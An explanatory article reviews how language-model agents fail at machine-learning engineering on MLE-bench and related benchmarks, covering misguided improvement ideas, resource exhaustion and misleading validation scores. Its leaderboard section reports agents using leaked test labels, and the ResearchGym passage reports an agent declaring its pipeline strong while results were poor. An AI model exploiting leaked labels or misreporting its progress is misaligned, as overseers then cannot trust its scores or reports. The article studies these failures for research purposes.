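# How language-model agents fail at machine-learning engineering: wrong improvement ideas, exhausted resources and misleading validation scores

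## How does a language-model agent build a machine-learning model, and what counts as failure?

Machine-learning engineering is the work of turning a dataset into a model that makes useful predictions. It includes preparing the data, choosing a type of model, training it, measuring how well it does and revising it. Since about 2024, researchers have given more and more of this work to language-model agents. An agent here is a language model placed in a program that lets it write code, run the code, read the output and try again, often for a day or more without human help. The language model is called the backbone model, and the program around it, including its prompts, memory, tools and rules for choosing what to try next, is called the scaffold.

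Most of the evidence about these agents comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests with a fixed dataset, a fixed measure of success and a public ranking. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turned 75 finished Kaggle contests into a standard test, and nearly every later system has a reported result on it. The best agents now beat the median human entrant on most of these tasks, but they still pursue improvements that do not help, run out of memory or time, and adopt changes that improve results on their own checks but not on the final test.

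### One run, from description to submission

One of the 75 tasks is the 2019 APTOS contest, which asks for a model that grades photographs of the retina by the severity of diabetic eye disease. The agent starts with a written description, a few thousand photographs that clinicians have graded, and more photographs without grades. It must submit a file with a predicted grade for each ungraded photograph.

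AIDE, an agent introduced by Weco AI in 2024, illustrates the basic procedure and is the standard baseline in later work. It runs a greedy tree search in which each node is a complete training script and the scaffold keeps extending the script with the best score so far. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of step that the backbone model carries out in this search.

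In a draft step, the model writes a plan of three to five sentences and a script that trains a predictor, evaluates it and writes the submission file. For the retina task, a sensible first draft would take an image-recognition network already trained on everyday photographs and adjust it to predict the clinicians' grades. If the script crashes, the model gets the error message in a debug step and is told to write a short diagnosis and a repaired script. If the script works, the model is told in an improve step to make exactly one measurable change, such as a different network or a new training schedule. The scaffold adds a running summary of earlier designs and their scores to every draft and improve prompt.

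Each pass through the loop produces a candidate, which is one complete version of the training code together with its score. The script only prints text, so the score has to be extracted from that text. Toledo and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-4o, read the output and extract whether the script had succeeded and what score it had reached. They also capped each execution at four hours so that one slow training job could not use up the whole day.

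AIDE first writes a fixed number of draft scripts, then alternates between improving the best-scoring script so far and repairing broken ones. In the original MLE-bench experiments, it stopped after 24 hours or 500 candidate scripts, whichever came first. AIDE submits the predictions from the script with the best score.

### Training, validation and test data

A model can fit the examples it learned from almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, so engineers divide their data into three sets. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to fit the training data. Validation data consists of labelled examples held back from training, and the agent judges its candidate models by their performance on these examples, called the validation score. The agent never receives the labels for the test data, and performance on that data, called the test score, is used only for the final grade.

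Chance can make the score on a single validation set too high or too low, particularly when the set is small. AIDE usually addresses this with five-fold cross-validation. The script splits the labelled data into five equal parts and trains five times, each time leaving out a different part and scoring the model on it. The validation score is the mean of the five results. If the retina model reaches 0.90, 0.92, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.93 on the five parts, its validation score is 0.91. This estimate is more stable because every labelled photograph is used once for validation, but it requires five training runs instead of one.

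Human entrants on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a score on a public leaderboard, which Kaggle computes separately from the private one that settles the final ranking. MLE-bench gives agents no such score. Its checking tool reports only whether a submission file has a valid format. The benchmark withholds the score because a test measures performance on new data only as long as nobody has used it to make choices. An agent that could look up its test score after every change would end up picking the candidate that happened to suit those particular examples. Chan and colleagues graded agents against the private leaderboard because some people's Kaggle submissions had overfit the public one.

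The restriction also matches ordinary practice, since an engineer who builds a model for future use has no future data to check it on. The whole search therefore depends on the validation score, which is an imperfect guide to the test score. The validation-test gap is the difference between how well a candidate performs on validation data and how well it performs on test data. Toledo and colleagues estimated the gap's effect on the 22 easiest tasks, mainly with the DeepSeek R1 model, one H200 GPU and 24 hours per run. Choosing each run's final candidate by test score would have raised the share of runs winning a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

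### MLE-bench and its medals

Chan and colleagues at OpenAI started from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, removed those organised by community members, and screened the remaining 586 by hand for relevance to present-day work. They kept 75, which cover images, text, tables, audio and other signals. Kaggle often keeps its test labels private even after a competition ends, so for many tasks the team made a new test set from the public training data, normally using a tenth of it, and checked that a sample submission scored about the same on the old and new sets.

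They also sorted the tasks by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding training time. The 22 low-complexity tasks take under two hours, the 38 medium-complexity tasks take two to ten hours, and the 15 high-complexity tasks take more than ten.

In the standard set-up, an agent has 24 hours per task on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory. The agent must train a model to make the predictions. It may not write in answers from its own knowledge or look up solutions online, and a plagiarism detector compares its code with the top 50 public notebooks for the contest. Public solutions may still have been in the backbone model's training text. One pass over all 75 tasks takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so many groups run only part of the benchmark or run it only once.

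The grader compares the agent's test score with the original private leaderboard and awards the medal that the score would have won. Kaggle's thresholds depend on the number of teams:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | best 40% | best 20% | best 10% |
| 100 to 249 | best 40% | best 20% | first 10 places |
| 250 to 999 | first 100 places | first 50 places | first 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |
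| 1,000 or more | best 10% | best 5% | first 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |

The medal rate is the share of runs whose test score would have earned at least bronze. It is a demanding measure, because when the benchmark appeared only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. A run that produces no valid file normally still counts as a run without a medal, a convention that *Praxist* (2026), a paper on a more recent agent, states explicitly. A low medal rate can therefore reflect mediocre models, runs without a valid file, or both.

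Papers often use one of two smaller versions of the benchmark. MLE-bench Lite consists of the 22 low-complexity tasks. MLE-bench-30, which OpenAI used in the GPT-5 system card, has 5 low-, 20 medium- and 5 high-complexity tasks, so it measures performance on hard problems better than Lite does.

### Percentile rank

Medals have a drawback as a measuring instrument, because a tiny difference in score can decide whether a run counts as a success. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, prefer the percentile rank, the position a run would have taken on the contest's leaderboard on a scale from 0 (last) to 100 (first):

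P = 100(N − R)/(N − 1)

Here N is the number of entries and R is the run's rank, with 1 the best. The percentile rank, P, is the percentage of the other entries that the run beats. With 1,001 entries and a rank of 101, P = 100 × 900/1,000 = 90. That run wins no medal, because bronze in a contest of this size stops at rank 100. A run at rank 100 would win bronze with a percentile rank of 90.1.

On a real leaderboard, even a near-perfect score can fail to earn a medal. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a contest on spotting cactuses in aerial photographs in which 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. A submission scoring 0.99996 ranks at the 87.7th percentile and gets no medal. The medal rate also doesn't reflect large progress lower on the leaderboard, such as an agent's climb from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard task.

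The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On MLE-bench-30, Hambardzumyan and colleagues list a rival system, CobraAgent, with a higher medal rate after 24 hours than their own best configuration (78.9% against 72.2%) but a lower mean percentile rank (72.7 against 81.5). CobraAgent won gold in 16.7% of runs, while their own system did so in 41.1%. Percentile rank seems better for comparing methods because it uses the whole range of outcomes, but most papers still report the medal rate.

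### Systems that recur

Toledo and colleagues at Meta built the AIRA-dojo framework to study the components of agents like AIDE. It separates the rule that picks the next candidate from the steps that rewrite it, so researchers can change one while holding the other fixed.

Its successor, AIRA2, was published in 2026. It keeps a population of candidates that up to eight workers modify in parallel, each with its own GPU. A separate process scores every candidate on labels hidden from the workers and reserves another portion of the labelled data for choosing the final submission.

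MLEvolve (2026) searches over branching versions of the code, making new calls to the underlying language model to produce each version. *TraceML* (2026), a study comparing the working histories of agents and people, reports that MLEvolve's search journal lists one parent for each version and separately records any borrowing between branches.

OpenAI's Codex command-line agent has no search tree. Its backbone model edits files and runs commands in a single working directory, so *TraceML* had to save snapshots of that directory to reconstruct what the agent had tried.

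### Where agents stand

In the first MLE-bench results, from October 2024, the best combination was OpenAI's o1-preview model in the AIDE scaffold, which won medals in 16.9% of runs. The leading systems in 2026 win medals on more than two thirds of the tasks. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on all 75 tasks alongside those of its own system, which first lists what makes a task hard and then tests remedies one at a time. The table below draws on that collection and adds results on smaller task sets. The AIDE row dates from 2024 and the others from 2026.

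| System | Backbone model | Hardware and time | Tasks | Medal rate | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 1 A10, 24 h | 75 | 16.9% | – |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | H200, 12 h | 75 | 65.3% | – |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | up to 2 GPUs, 24 h | 75 | 70.2% | – |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | A100, 24 h | 75 | 70.7% | – |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 A100, 24 h | 75 | 70.7% | – |
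| Pro² Agent | same | 1 A100, 48 h | 75 | 76.0% | – |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8 H200, 24 h | MLE-bench-30 | 72.2% | 81.5 |
| AIRA2 | same | 8 H200, 72 h | MLE-bench-30 | 76.7% | 83.1 |
| Malena | GLM 5.2 | 1 A100, 24 h | 30 tasks, some repaired | 62.5% | – |

These rows are not a reliable ranking of the agents. The two Pro² Agent results come from one run per time budget, and the increase from 70.7% to 76.0% is only four more medals out of 75. Hardware also has a large effect. With Gemini 3.0, AIRA2 reached a mean percentile of 56.8 after 24 hours on one GPU and 71.8 on eight. Switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro, again on eight GPUs, added almost ten points. Both differences are larger than most of the gaps between rival designs.

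Scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard also need caution because some agents used leaked test labels. Data leakage is information that reaches a model in training or validation but would not be available for new data, and some MLE-bench tasks contain files that give away test labels. The leaderboard has a "Known Leakage" column, where a tick on entries since late April 2025 means the developers reported that their agent used such labels. In February 2026 the two highest entries both had a tick. Disarray scored 77.8%, with several backbone models and 24 hours per task, and LoongFlow scored 62.7%. The best entries without a tick scored 61.3%, and one of them, MLEvolve, used Gemini 3 Pro Preview and half the usual time. Because the column relies on developers' own statements, a blank cell shows only that nobody declared a leak. In their comparison, Chen and colleagues excluded submissions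 that used feedback from the test set.

Researchers disagree about how much credit the scaffolds deserve. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared four published scaffolds with Malena, a single long coding session with a handful of tools, using the same backbone model, hardware and time limit. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals on 62.5% of the tasks, while the best of the four scaffolds won them on 47.1%. A scaffold outperformed Malena on average only with a much smaller backbone model, Gemma 4 31B, where MLEvolve came out ahead but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The comparison covers 30 tasks, and the team acknowledges that it may have tuned Malena more carefully than the scaffolds. Still, few comparisons in this field match the conditions so closely, and the result suggests that a good part of the rise since 2024 came from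 better backbone models and from giving them direct access to a computer.

### Three failures, and when they show

Identifying the point at which a run went wrong is more useful for understanding failure than checking whether it won a medal. A run can win gold after dozens of wasted attempts, or miss a medal despite steady progress on a hard problem. One invented run on the retina task can illustrate the main points at which things go wrong.

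Suppose the agent doubles the height and width of its images in the third hour. Each image now takes four times the memory, so the GPU runs out of memory and the script crashes without producing a score. This is a resource failure, meaning a run that yields no usable result because it exceeded memory, disk or time. It may stop one execution of a script or end the whole attempt. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found that some agents ended their own attempts by issuing commands that overloaded the machine's disk or memory. The agents also rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run.

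The agent recovers by feeding the network fewer images at a time. It then adds a step that brightens the photographs, reasoning that poor exposure hides the signs of disease. The script runs, but the score does not change because the photographs were already well exposed. The brightening step is a hallucinated optimisation direction, a proposed improvement whose stated reason is plausible but contradicted or unsupported by the data, the logs or the code. Many reasonable experiments also fail, so the label applies only when the evidence available at the time contradicted the reason or did not support it.

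Near the end, the agent uses the validation photographs to adjust the cut-offs between grades, then scores the result on the same photographs. The validation score rises because the cut-offs now fit those photographs, and the agent submits this version. The gain disappears on the test photographs. This is a validation blindspot, a flaw in how the agent scores its own work that lets it accept a change that does not help, or hurts, on test data.

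The three failures give the agent different amounts of information. A resource failure usually produces an error message or a timeout, which the agent can use in the next debug step. After an unhelpful idea, the agent sees a flat or falling score, but it can't tell from the score alone whether the reason for the idea or the code was wrong. A validation blindspot looks like success to the agent, and only the grader, who has the test labels, can detect it. One failure can also make another more likely. An agent short of time may replace five-fold cross-validation with a single split, and the noisier score makes it easier to mistake luck for progress.

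## Why do agents propose improvements that do not help?

At each improve step, the backbone model has a validation score, the script's printed output, the code and usually a summary of earlier attempts. From these it must infer what is limiting the score and which change would raise it. Hallucinated optimisation directions arise during this inference, before the agent edits any code.

Training a neural network also involves choosing which changes to make, but there the choice can be calculated. For every internal parameter, the training program computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. These values form the gradient, and each training step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. No such calculation exists for changes to a training script. Using larger images and training for longer would each produce a different version of the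 retina script, and the agent can only find out which scores better by running both.

A validation score alone reveals little about what is limiting performance. A score of 0.91 could result from a network that is too small, a run that stopped too early, photographs reduced so much that the smallest lesions vanished, or grades on which the clinicians disagreed. The log can rule some of these out. A low error on the training photographs and a much higher one on the validation photographs points to overfitting, meaning that the network has learned peculiarities of its training examples. If both errors are high and still falling when the run ends, the network is probably underfitting, meaning that it has trained too little. But the log contains only what the agent wrote the script to print. When the log doesn't show the cause, the backbone model relies on general knowledge of what tends to help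 with similar tasks.

Proposals that come from general knowledge tend to resemble one another. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents five research problems and compared the methods the agents proposed. One problem was to teach an image classifier new categories without erasing the old ones. The team examined more than 20 runs on this problem, and in every one the agent combined small trainable add-ons to an existing network with a penalty for changing parameters that mattered to earlier categories. The agents gave these methods different names, such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA. The task left the approach open and the prompt encouraged agents to search the literature, but they rarely did. The team suspects that the baseline code the agents were given often determined their approach.

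### Wrong diagnosis, wrong data or wrong code

A proposal can fail because the agent has misjudged what limits the score. Suppose the retina network does badly on both training and validation photographs, and the agent responds with techniques to prevent overfitting, which is when a network fits its training data too closely. This network does not yet fit its training data well, so the techniques will probably make it worse.

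In *MLRC-BENCH*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) gave an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the task of making a trained image model forget certain examples while keeping its other abilities. The agent's solution fell almost as far below the supplied baseline as the best human entry stood above it. The researchers traced this result to the agent's mistake of treating forgetting and keeping as separate goals instead of balancing them in a single one.

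An idea can also be sound in general and wrong for the data at hand. Rotating images at random during training helps with satellite photographs, which have no natural top, but it harms a model that reads handwritten digits, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Ideas borrowed from earlier tasks work when the new task is similar. GPT-4o scored far better on rainfall prediction than on any other task in MLRC-Bench, and Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues think this is probably because similar solutions are easy to find online.

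In other cases the idea suits the data but the code does not implement it. One ResearchGym problem asks for a better way to train simulated robots by trial and error. The researchers gave a GPT-5 agent a hint describing the published solution, which trains a generator to produce extra practice data. The agent's plan followed the hint closely, but its generator never produced anything, and the counter for synthetic data was zero at every checkpoint. The robots ended with an average reward of 71, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. That score is not evidence that synthetic practice data is useless for this problem, because the run never used any.

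The right response depends on which of these errors occurred. The agent should look for another cause if its diagnosis was wrong, drop the idea if it does not suit the data, and fix the code and try again if it was faulty. An agent that considers only scores will sometimes discard a good idea because of a bug.

### When a failed proposal counts as hallucinated

A failed proposal counts as hallucinated only if the evidence available beforehand contradicted or did not support the reason given for it. In the retina example, a few lines of code could have measured the photographs' average brightness and shown that they did not need brightening. If the measurement had instead shown that a third of the photographs were very dark, and brightening them still had not helped, the proposal would have been an ordinary failed experiment.

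The label therefore applies to the reason for a change, regardless of its effect on the score. An unfounded change can raise the validation score by luck, and the agent may then apply the same false reasoning again. Counting hallucinated directions requires comparing each stated reason with the data, log and code as they stood at the time, which medal rates can't do. Most of the figures below measure something close to that count, such as how often agents' ideas beat a baseline or how many proposed changes pass a check.

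### A molecular task, step by step

Entrants in the Kaggle contest champs-scalar-coupling predict the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe how AIRA2 reached a gold-medal score there with a Gemini 3-series model, eight H200 GPUs and a 72-hour limit. Each script run could last up to nine hours.

The agent had already done well with SchNet, a neural network designed for molecules. The contest computes the error separately for each type of atom pair, and the range of values differs between types, so at step 13 the agent trained eight separate networks instead of one. The score rose. The contest's scoring rule had given the agent a clear reason for this change before the run began.

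At step 14 the agent gave the networks the auxiliary task of predicting Mulliken charges, which are estimates of how electric charge is distributed over the atoms. The organisers had supplied these charges as supplementary data. Training on a related task can help a network learn internal features that are useful for the main one, but here the validation score fell.

At step 15 the agent compared the new candidate with its predecessors and examined the log. Training had taken 15 minutes, less than 3% of the time available, and the error was still falling when it stopped. The agent concluded that the networks had underfitted and had not yet benefited from the charges. It kept the auxiliary task, enlarged the networks and trained them for much longer, and this version earned a bronze-level score. In the next step the agent borrowed a data-preparation method from a much weaker candidate, after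 which the score rose to silver and eventually gold. No other agent with published results had won a medal in this contest.

A greedy agent would probably have concluded instead that the Mulliken charges do not help. AIDE always extends the best-scoring script, so it would have gone back to the version from step 13 and tried something else. Its running summary would have listed the charges next to a lower score. Every later prompt would have included that entry as evidence against the charges, even though the log had already shown that the trial was too short to tell whether they helped.

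AIRA2 could continue from the lower-scoring version because it picks candidates by a weighted lottery. With N candidates ranked from 1 (best) to N, the probability of picking the one at rank r is

p(r) = (N − r + 1)^(1/T) / S

Here S is the sum of the same expression over all N candidates, and T controls how strongly the lottery favours high ranks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set T to 0.2, which makes the exponent 5. In a population of 14, the best candidate has a 35% chance of being selected and the second best has 24%. The scaffold also shows the agent how long each command took, which makes a 15-minute run easy to notice.

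The example has limits as evidence. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose it to illustrate good behaviour, and they did not run a greedy agent from the same point for comparison. Step 15 also changed network size and training length at the same time, and none of the steps they describe trains the larger networks for longer without the charges. The diagnosis of underfitting is well supported, but the benefit of the auxiliary task remains unproven.

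### How often agents' ideas beat a baseline

Medals on MLE-bench are a poor measure of an agent's ideas, because standard methods are often enough to win one. Two benchmarks built on research problems test more directly whether agents can find improvements beyond these methods.

MLRC-Bench, from 2025, consists of seven competitions held at machine-learning conferences. Each comes with working baseline code, and Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues convert an agent's test score to a scale on which the baseline is 0 and the best human entry is 100:

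s′ = 100 × (s_agent − s_baseline) / (s_human − s_baseline)

The best agent used Google's gemini-exp-1206 model in a general-purpose scaffold called MLAB. On average, it closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the best human, counting only the best of its eight attempts at each task. The attempts were mostly limited to five hours on a single GPU with 16 or 48 GB of memory. The agent closed 43.1% of the gap on rainfall prediction, but averaged only 3.7% on the other six tasks. As most models refined their solutions within a run, their scripts became longer and slower, while performance levelled off after a few rounds. All of these models are now well out of date, so the results are mainly useful as an early reference point.

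The team also had OpenAI's o1 model rate each idea from 1 to 5 for innovativeness. The rank correlation between that rating and performance on the test data was −0.06, where 1 means that two orderings agree perfectly and values close to 0 mean that they are unrelated. The ideas that o1 considered innovative therefore did no better than the rest. This may be partly because o1 is a weak judge, or because the agents implemented good ideas badly. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about scaffolds that have a language model rank proposals before running any of them.

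Giving the agents ideas had mixed effects. GPT-4o averaged 5.4 without help, 3.5 with ideas from published papers and top human entrants, and 7.1 with ideas generated by an o1-based system. In a separate test of repeated attempts, human ideas did raise the chance that at least one attempt would close 5% of the gap. A plausible explanation is that a good idea helps only in the occasional attempt that implements it properly. The gemini-exp-1206 agent fixed only 17.2% of the errors it encountered when running its code.

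ResearchGym, published in February 2026, found a similar weakness in a stronger model. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five papers that won distinction at 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the older baselines. A GPT-5 agent then had 12 hours, one A100 GPU and $10 of model use to beat the strongest baseline. It succeeded in 1 of 15 runs. When the team gave the best run on each problem another 12 hours and $10, the results did not improve.

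The successful run was on a problem about explaining predictions from time series. The agent beat the withheld method on average, but it beat the baseline on only one of the two versions of the main measure. It scored 0.589 on that version, against 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the withheld method, and 0.525 on the other, where the baseline scored 0.573. The team also tried Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, with a limit of 24 hours and $20. Neither matched the withheld method on any of the five problems.

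To separate bad ideas from bad execution, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the GPT-5 agent a short description of each withheld method. If the agent had lacked only the right idea, these hints should have brought it close to the published results. None of the hinted runs matched the method described in the hint, and the team concludes that execution is the more serious bottleneck. The evidence is thin, because there is only one hinted result per problem and scores varied widely between runs. The missing idea may have mattered on a problem about preparing materials-science text for a language model, where the hinted run reached 83% of the published score and the best of three ordinary runs reached 49%.

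The agents predicted their results poorly. During the run with the generator that produced nothing, the agent predicted that "Returns should improve substantially". It later wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when the average reward was about 17. It made these statements after changing code or starting new jobs, without running a test first. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw subtler versions of this overconfidence in many runs. Agents committed to a method early and skipped basic checks, such as reproducing the baseline's score. When results were poor, they blamed the training settings or the length of training rather than the method.

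AIRA2 also diagnosed too little training on the molecular task, where the diagnosis held up. An agent can give this explanation for almost any bad result, so it needs support from the log. On the molecular task, the log showed a very short run and an error that was still falling. In the robot run, the log showed that there was no synthetic data, which more training would not have fixed.

### Treating the diagnosis as a gradient

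If agents propose unhelpful changes because they diagnose problems poorly, one remedy is to build the scaffold around diagnosis. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reasoning as Gradient* with an agent called Gome. They argue that search-based agents reduce each run to a score, use it mainly to choose which version to keep, and lose the information in the log about how to improve. Gome has the backbone model use the log to work out what to change next. The researchers liken the direction this gives to a gradient.

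Gome follows four lines of work in parallel, and each repeats the same cycle:

1. It runs the current script and collects the score, the log and the differences between this code and the best version so far.
2. After an automatic check of the output format, the backbone model looks for data leakage and asks whether the change had the effect that its hypothesis predicted. It then accepts or rejects the change.
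3. If the model accepts the change, the hypothesis, the feedback and the difference in score go into a memory that all four lines share.
4. The model lists the problems that it sees, writes a hypothesis for each, and chooses one to implement. It can also reuse or adapt hypotheses from the shared memory.

The source of the hypotheses changes as the agent gains experience. Gome computes a weight

λ = max(0, 3 − ⌊(3a + 2f)/8⌋)

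where a is the number of accepted changes, f is the number of failed ones, and the brackets mean rounding down. At the start λ is 3, and the model works only from the task description and the current best code. After four failures λ drops to 2, and the model also looks for problems in the record of past runs. After 12 failures or eight successes λ reaches 0, and from then on every problem it sets out to solve comes from that record. General knowledge therefore shapes the early proposals, while later ones have to start from something that happened in a run.

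With GPT-5, 12 hours and one V100 GPU, Gome won medals in 35.1% of runs across all 75 MLE-bench tasks. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced its structured diagnosis with simple error-correction prompts, the medal rate fell to 25.8%. Removing the shared memory or the parallel lines of work lowered it less. Most proposed changes failed Gome's checks even in the complete system, where 41.1% passed, and replacing the diagnosis cut that share to 22.6%. The share depends on the backbone model's own judgement, so the medal rate is firmer evidence.

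The team also compared Gome with a tree-search version across ten backbone models. The tree-search version keeps the same checks and infrastructure but chooses which script to extend by its past scores, and it generates three candidates each time. The results for five of the models show the pattern:

| Backbone model | Gome, medal rate | Tree-search version, medal rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
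| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 5.3% | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 13.8% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.4% | 22.7% | +0.7 |
| o3 | 32.5% | 26.7% | +5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 28.0% | +7.1 |

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to hallucinated diagnoses in the weaker models. Gome builds each version on the previous diagnosis, so a confident but wrong diagnosis misleads later steps, whereas a tree search can abandon the branch and continue from another.

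The upper half of the table supports this account less firmly than the lower half. One task makes up 1.3% of the benchmark, so the differences for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 amount to 0.5 to 1.5 tasks, averaged over two or three runs. The leads with o3 and GPT-5 are several times larger than Gome's standard errors of 1.2 and 0.4 points. Medal rates also can't show why a weaker model lost, since it could have diagnosed the problem correctly and then written broken code.

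The team acknowledges that the comparison with gradients is loose. A computed gradient reliably gives the direction in which the training error falls, at least for small steps, but a language model's diagnosis can suggest the wrong change without any warning. The method also assumes that repeated repairs will improve a script, and it may get stuck when the task needs an entirely different approach.

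### Checking a gain and the reason for it

The same training script scores differently with different random seeds, because chance affects details such as the initial parameter values and the order of the examples. Suppose the retina script scores 0.910 and a change raises the score to 0.915. Three runs of the original might score 0.910, 0.908 and 0.912, and three runs of the new version 0.915, 0.907 and 0.911. The averages are 0.910 and 0.911, so the gain shrinks from 0.005 to 0.001. Scores can vary far more than this between seeds. In the robot run, one seed ended with an average reward of 14 and another with 182.

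Running every candidate three times would triple the compute needed, so it makes sense to re-run only the few that matter most. Gome re-runs its leading candidates with several seeds before the final submission, but it then keeps the best result. Picking the highest of several scores favours lucky runs, so choosing by average score would be safer. None of the three ablations removed this step, so its separate contribution is unknown.

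Re-running also tests only whether a difference is real, not what caused it. On the molecular task, repeating the 15-minute training run would probably have produced another low score. A greedy agent would then have treated that score as further evidence that the charges did not help.

AIDE's improve prompt requires agents to change one thing at a time because this gives better information about causes. Garikaparthi and colleagues report a recurring failure in which agents changed several factors at once, or altered how they measured performance between runs, and then could not tell whether they were making progress. In the one run that beat its baseline, the agent made targeted changes and recorded the results. A single run is weak evidence for the rule, though, and the rule has a drawback because some changes work only in combination. A larger network often needs longer training before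 it overtakes a smaller one, so an agent that tests size alone in a 15-minute run may reject it. At step 15 of the molecular task, a sound procedure would have been to make the combined change and then remove its parts one by one.

Requiring evidence for each hypothesis has stronger experimental support, since Gome's medal rate fell by more than nine points without the structured diagnosis. The requirement probably works best when the evidence is a quantity the agent can easily measure, such as the average brightness of the photographs or the training error at the end of a run. In the robot example, a line of code that stopped the job when the synthetic-data counter stayed at zero would have exposed the fault early. Gome relies more on the judgement of a single backbone model, which proposes the hypothesis, interprets the log and decides whether the two agree, so it may wrongly confirm a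 diagnosis it made up.

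## How do agents decide what to try next, compared with skilled people?

After an idea fails, an agent can keep refining the current script, switch to another approach, or go back to an earlier one. Final scores reveal little about how it makes this choice, because careful experimenting and blind tuning can produce the same score. The sequence of edits is more informative, especially when compared with the edits people made on the same problem.

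Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a dataset for this comparison, *TraceML*, in August 2026. They reconstructed 4,465 work histories from 134 Kaggle contests, using successive notebook versions that people had saved publicly. Just under a quarter of the histories come from people in Kaggle's two highest tiers, Master and Grandmaster. On seven of the contests, the team also ran the agents Codex and MLEvolve for twelve hours at a time, both using OpenAI's small model gpt-5.4-mini. The comparisons use these seven contests, which account for 430 of the human histories.

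The people and the agents worked under very different conditions. People often worked for weeks, and their public notebooks leave out whatever they tried in private. The team did not report the agents' hardware. It treats the human histories as a picture of common practice and does not claim that this practice is optimal.

### Labelling each edit

A history is a series of code versions, and an edit is the change from one version to the next. For people, a version is a notebook they deliberately saved. For Codex, it is a change to the working directory that produced a submission. For MLEvolve, it is one node in the search tree, and each path from the first script to an end point is a separate history.

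Each edit has four labels. The action label records what the edit did, such as swapping a pretrained network or adding an input feature. One edit can have several actions. The intent label records the edit's apparent purpose, such as debugging or exploration. The other two labels record how much of the code changed and whether the score rose, fell or stayed the same.

One Grandmaster's work on predicting how hard a text is to read shows what such a history looks like. In four consecutive edits, this person

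1. switched to a larger language network and fixed a fault in how the code restored saved weights, which cut the error from 0.535 to 0.509;
2. added random noise to the training targets, without submitting the result for a score;
3. repaired the code that read the validation labels, after which the error reached 0.499, the best of the whole history;
4. trained for longer, which raised the error to 0.506.

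Two of the four edits repaired something that could have made the scores misleading.

The full dataset has about 151,000 versions, too many to label by hand, so the team had gpt-5.4-mini label a sample and then trained two much smaller models to imitate it. A reviewer who checked 100 intent labels by hand agreed with 81 of them, and agreed at least as often on agents' edits as on people's. For actions, the small model's agreement with gpt-5.4-mini on ten broad categories was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Small differences between people and agents could therefore come from labelling errors, but the main findings concern large differences.

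### Changing direction

*TraceML* counts an edit as a pivot if it changes the pretrained network, how the code represents the data, the training objective, or the validation method. On the retina task, replacing one image network with another would be a pivot, but training the same network for longer would not. People pivoted on 25% of their edits, Codex on 9% and MLEvolve on 58%.

The researchers then looked at the three edits after each pivot, counting an improvement as +1 and a worse score as −1. The average was +0.089 for people whose code was in a comparable state, so improvements slightly outnumbered worse scores. For MLEvolve it was −0.008, so the two were nearly equal. Making an agent pivot more often would therefore not be enough to make it search like a skilled person.

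About 20% of Codex's actions involved combining the predictions of several models, compared with 6% of people's. For MLEvolve, 38% of actions changed the model or its training, compared with 22% for people. Explicit error fixes appeared in 11.1% of people's edits but only 1.5% of Codex's.

The 9% figure for Codex is fragile because it comes from only ten runs, one of which contributed 1,017 of the 1,695 edits. In the six runs with more than 60 edits, Codex pivoted between 1.6% and 4.8% of the time. The other four runs had fewer than ten edits each. Two of them had no pivots, and the other two had rates of about 60%, based on four and five pivots. Counting every edit equally gives an overall rate of 2.8%. Codex was far below the human rate in every long run, so it does seem to change direction rarely, but the size of the difference is uncertain. MLEvolve's 58% comes from only three runs.

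These habits may also be specific to the two scaffolds and their small backbone model. In a one-hour trial of Claude Code with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model on the reading-difficulty contest, 36% of the agent's edits were labeled as exploration, compared with 8% for top-ranked people. The trial produced only 13 versions, but it suggests that agents do not all work the same way.

### Going back to abandoned work

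To detect returns to earlier approaches, the team compared versions by their contents. The overlap between two versions is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of features that describe them. If one version has eight features, another has seven, and they share six, the overlap is 6/9, or 0.67. A version counts as a return if its overlap with an earlier version is at least 0.6 and clearly higher than its overlap with the version just before it. The history must also have passed through something quite different in between, which prevents a long run of similar scripts from counting as a return.

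Top-ranked people returned to earlier work on 9% of eligible versions, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they had gone back to. Codex returned once in 658 eligible versions, and MLEvolve never did in 344. At the human rate, Codex would have returned about 60 times and MLEvolve about 31 times.

However, Codex recovered from drops in its score more often than top-ranked people did. It regained its previous best score 89% of the time, compared with 79% for people. It did so by further adjusting the current script, and only 56% of its recoveries set a new best score, compared with 96% for people.

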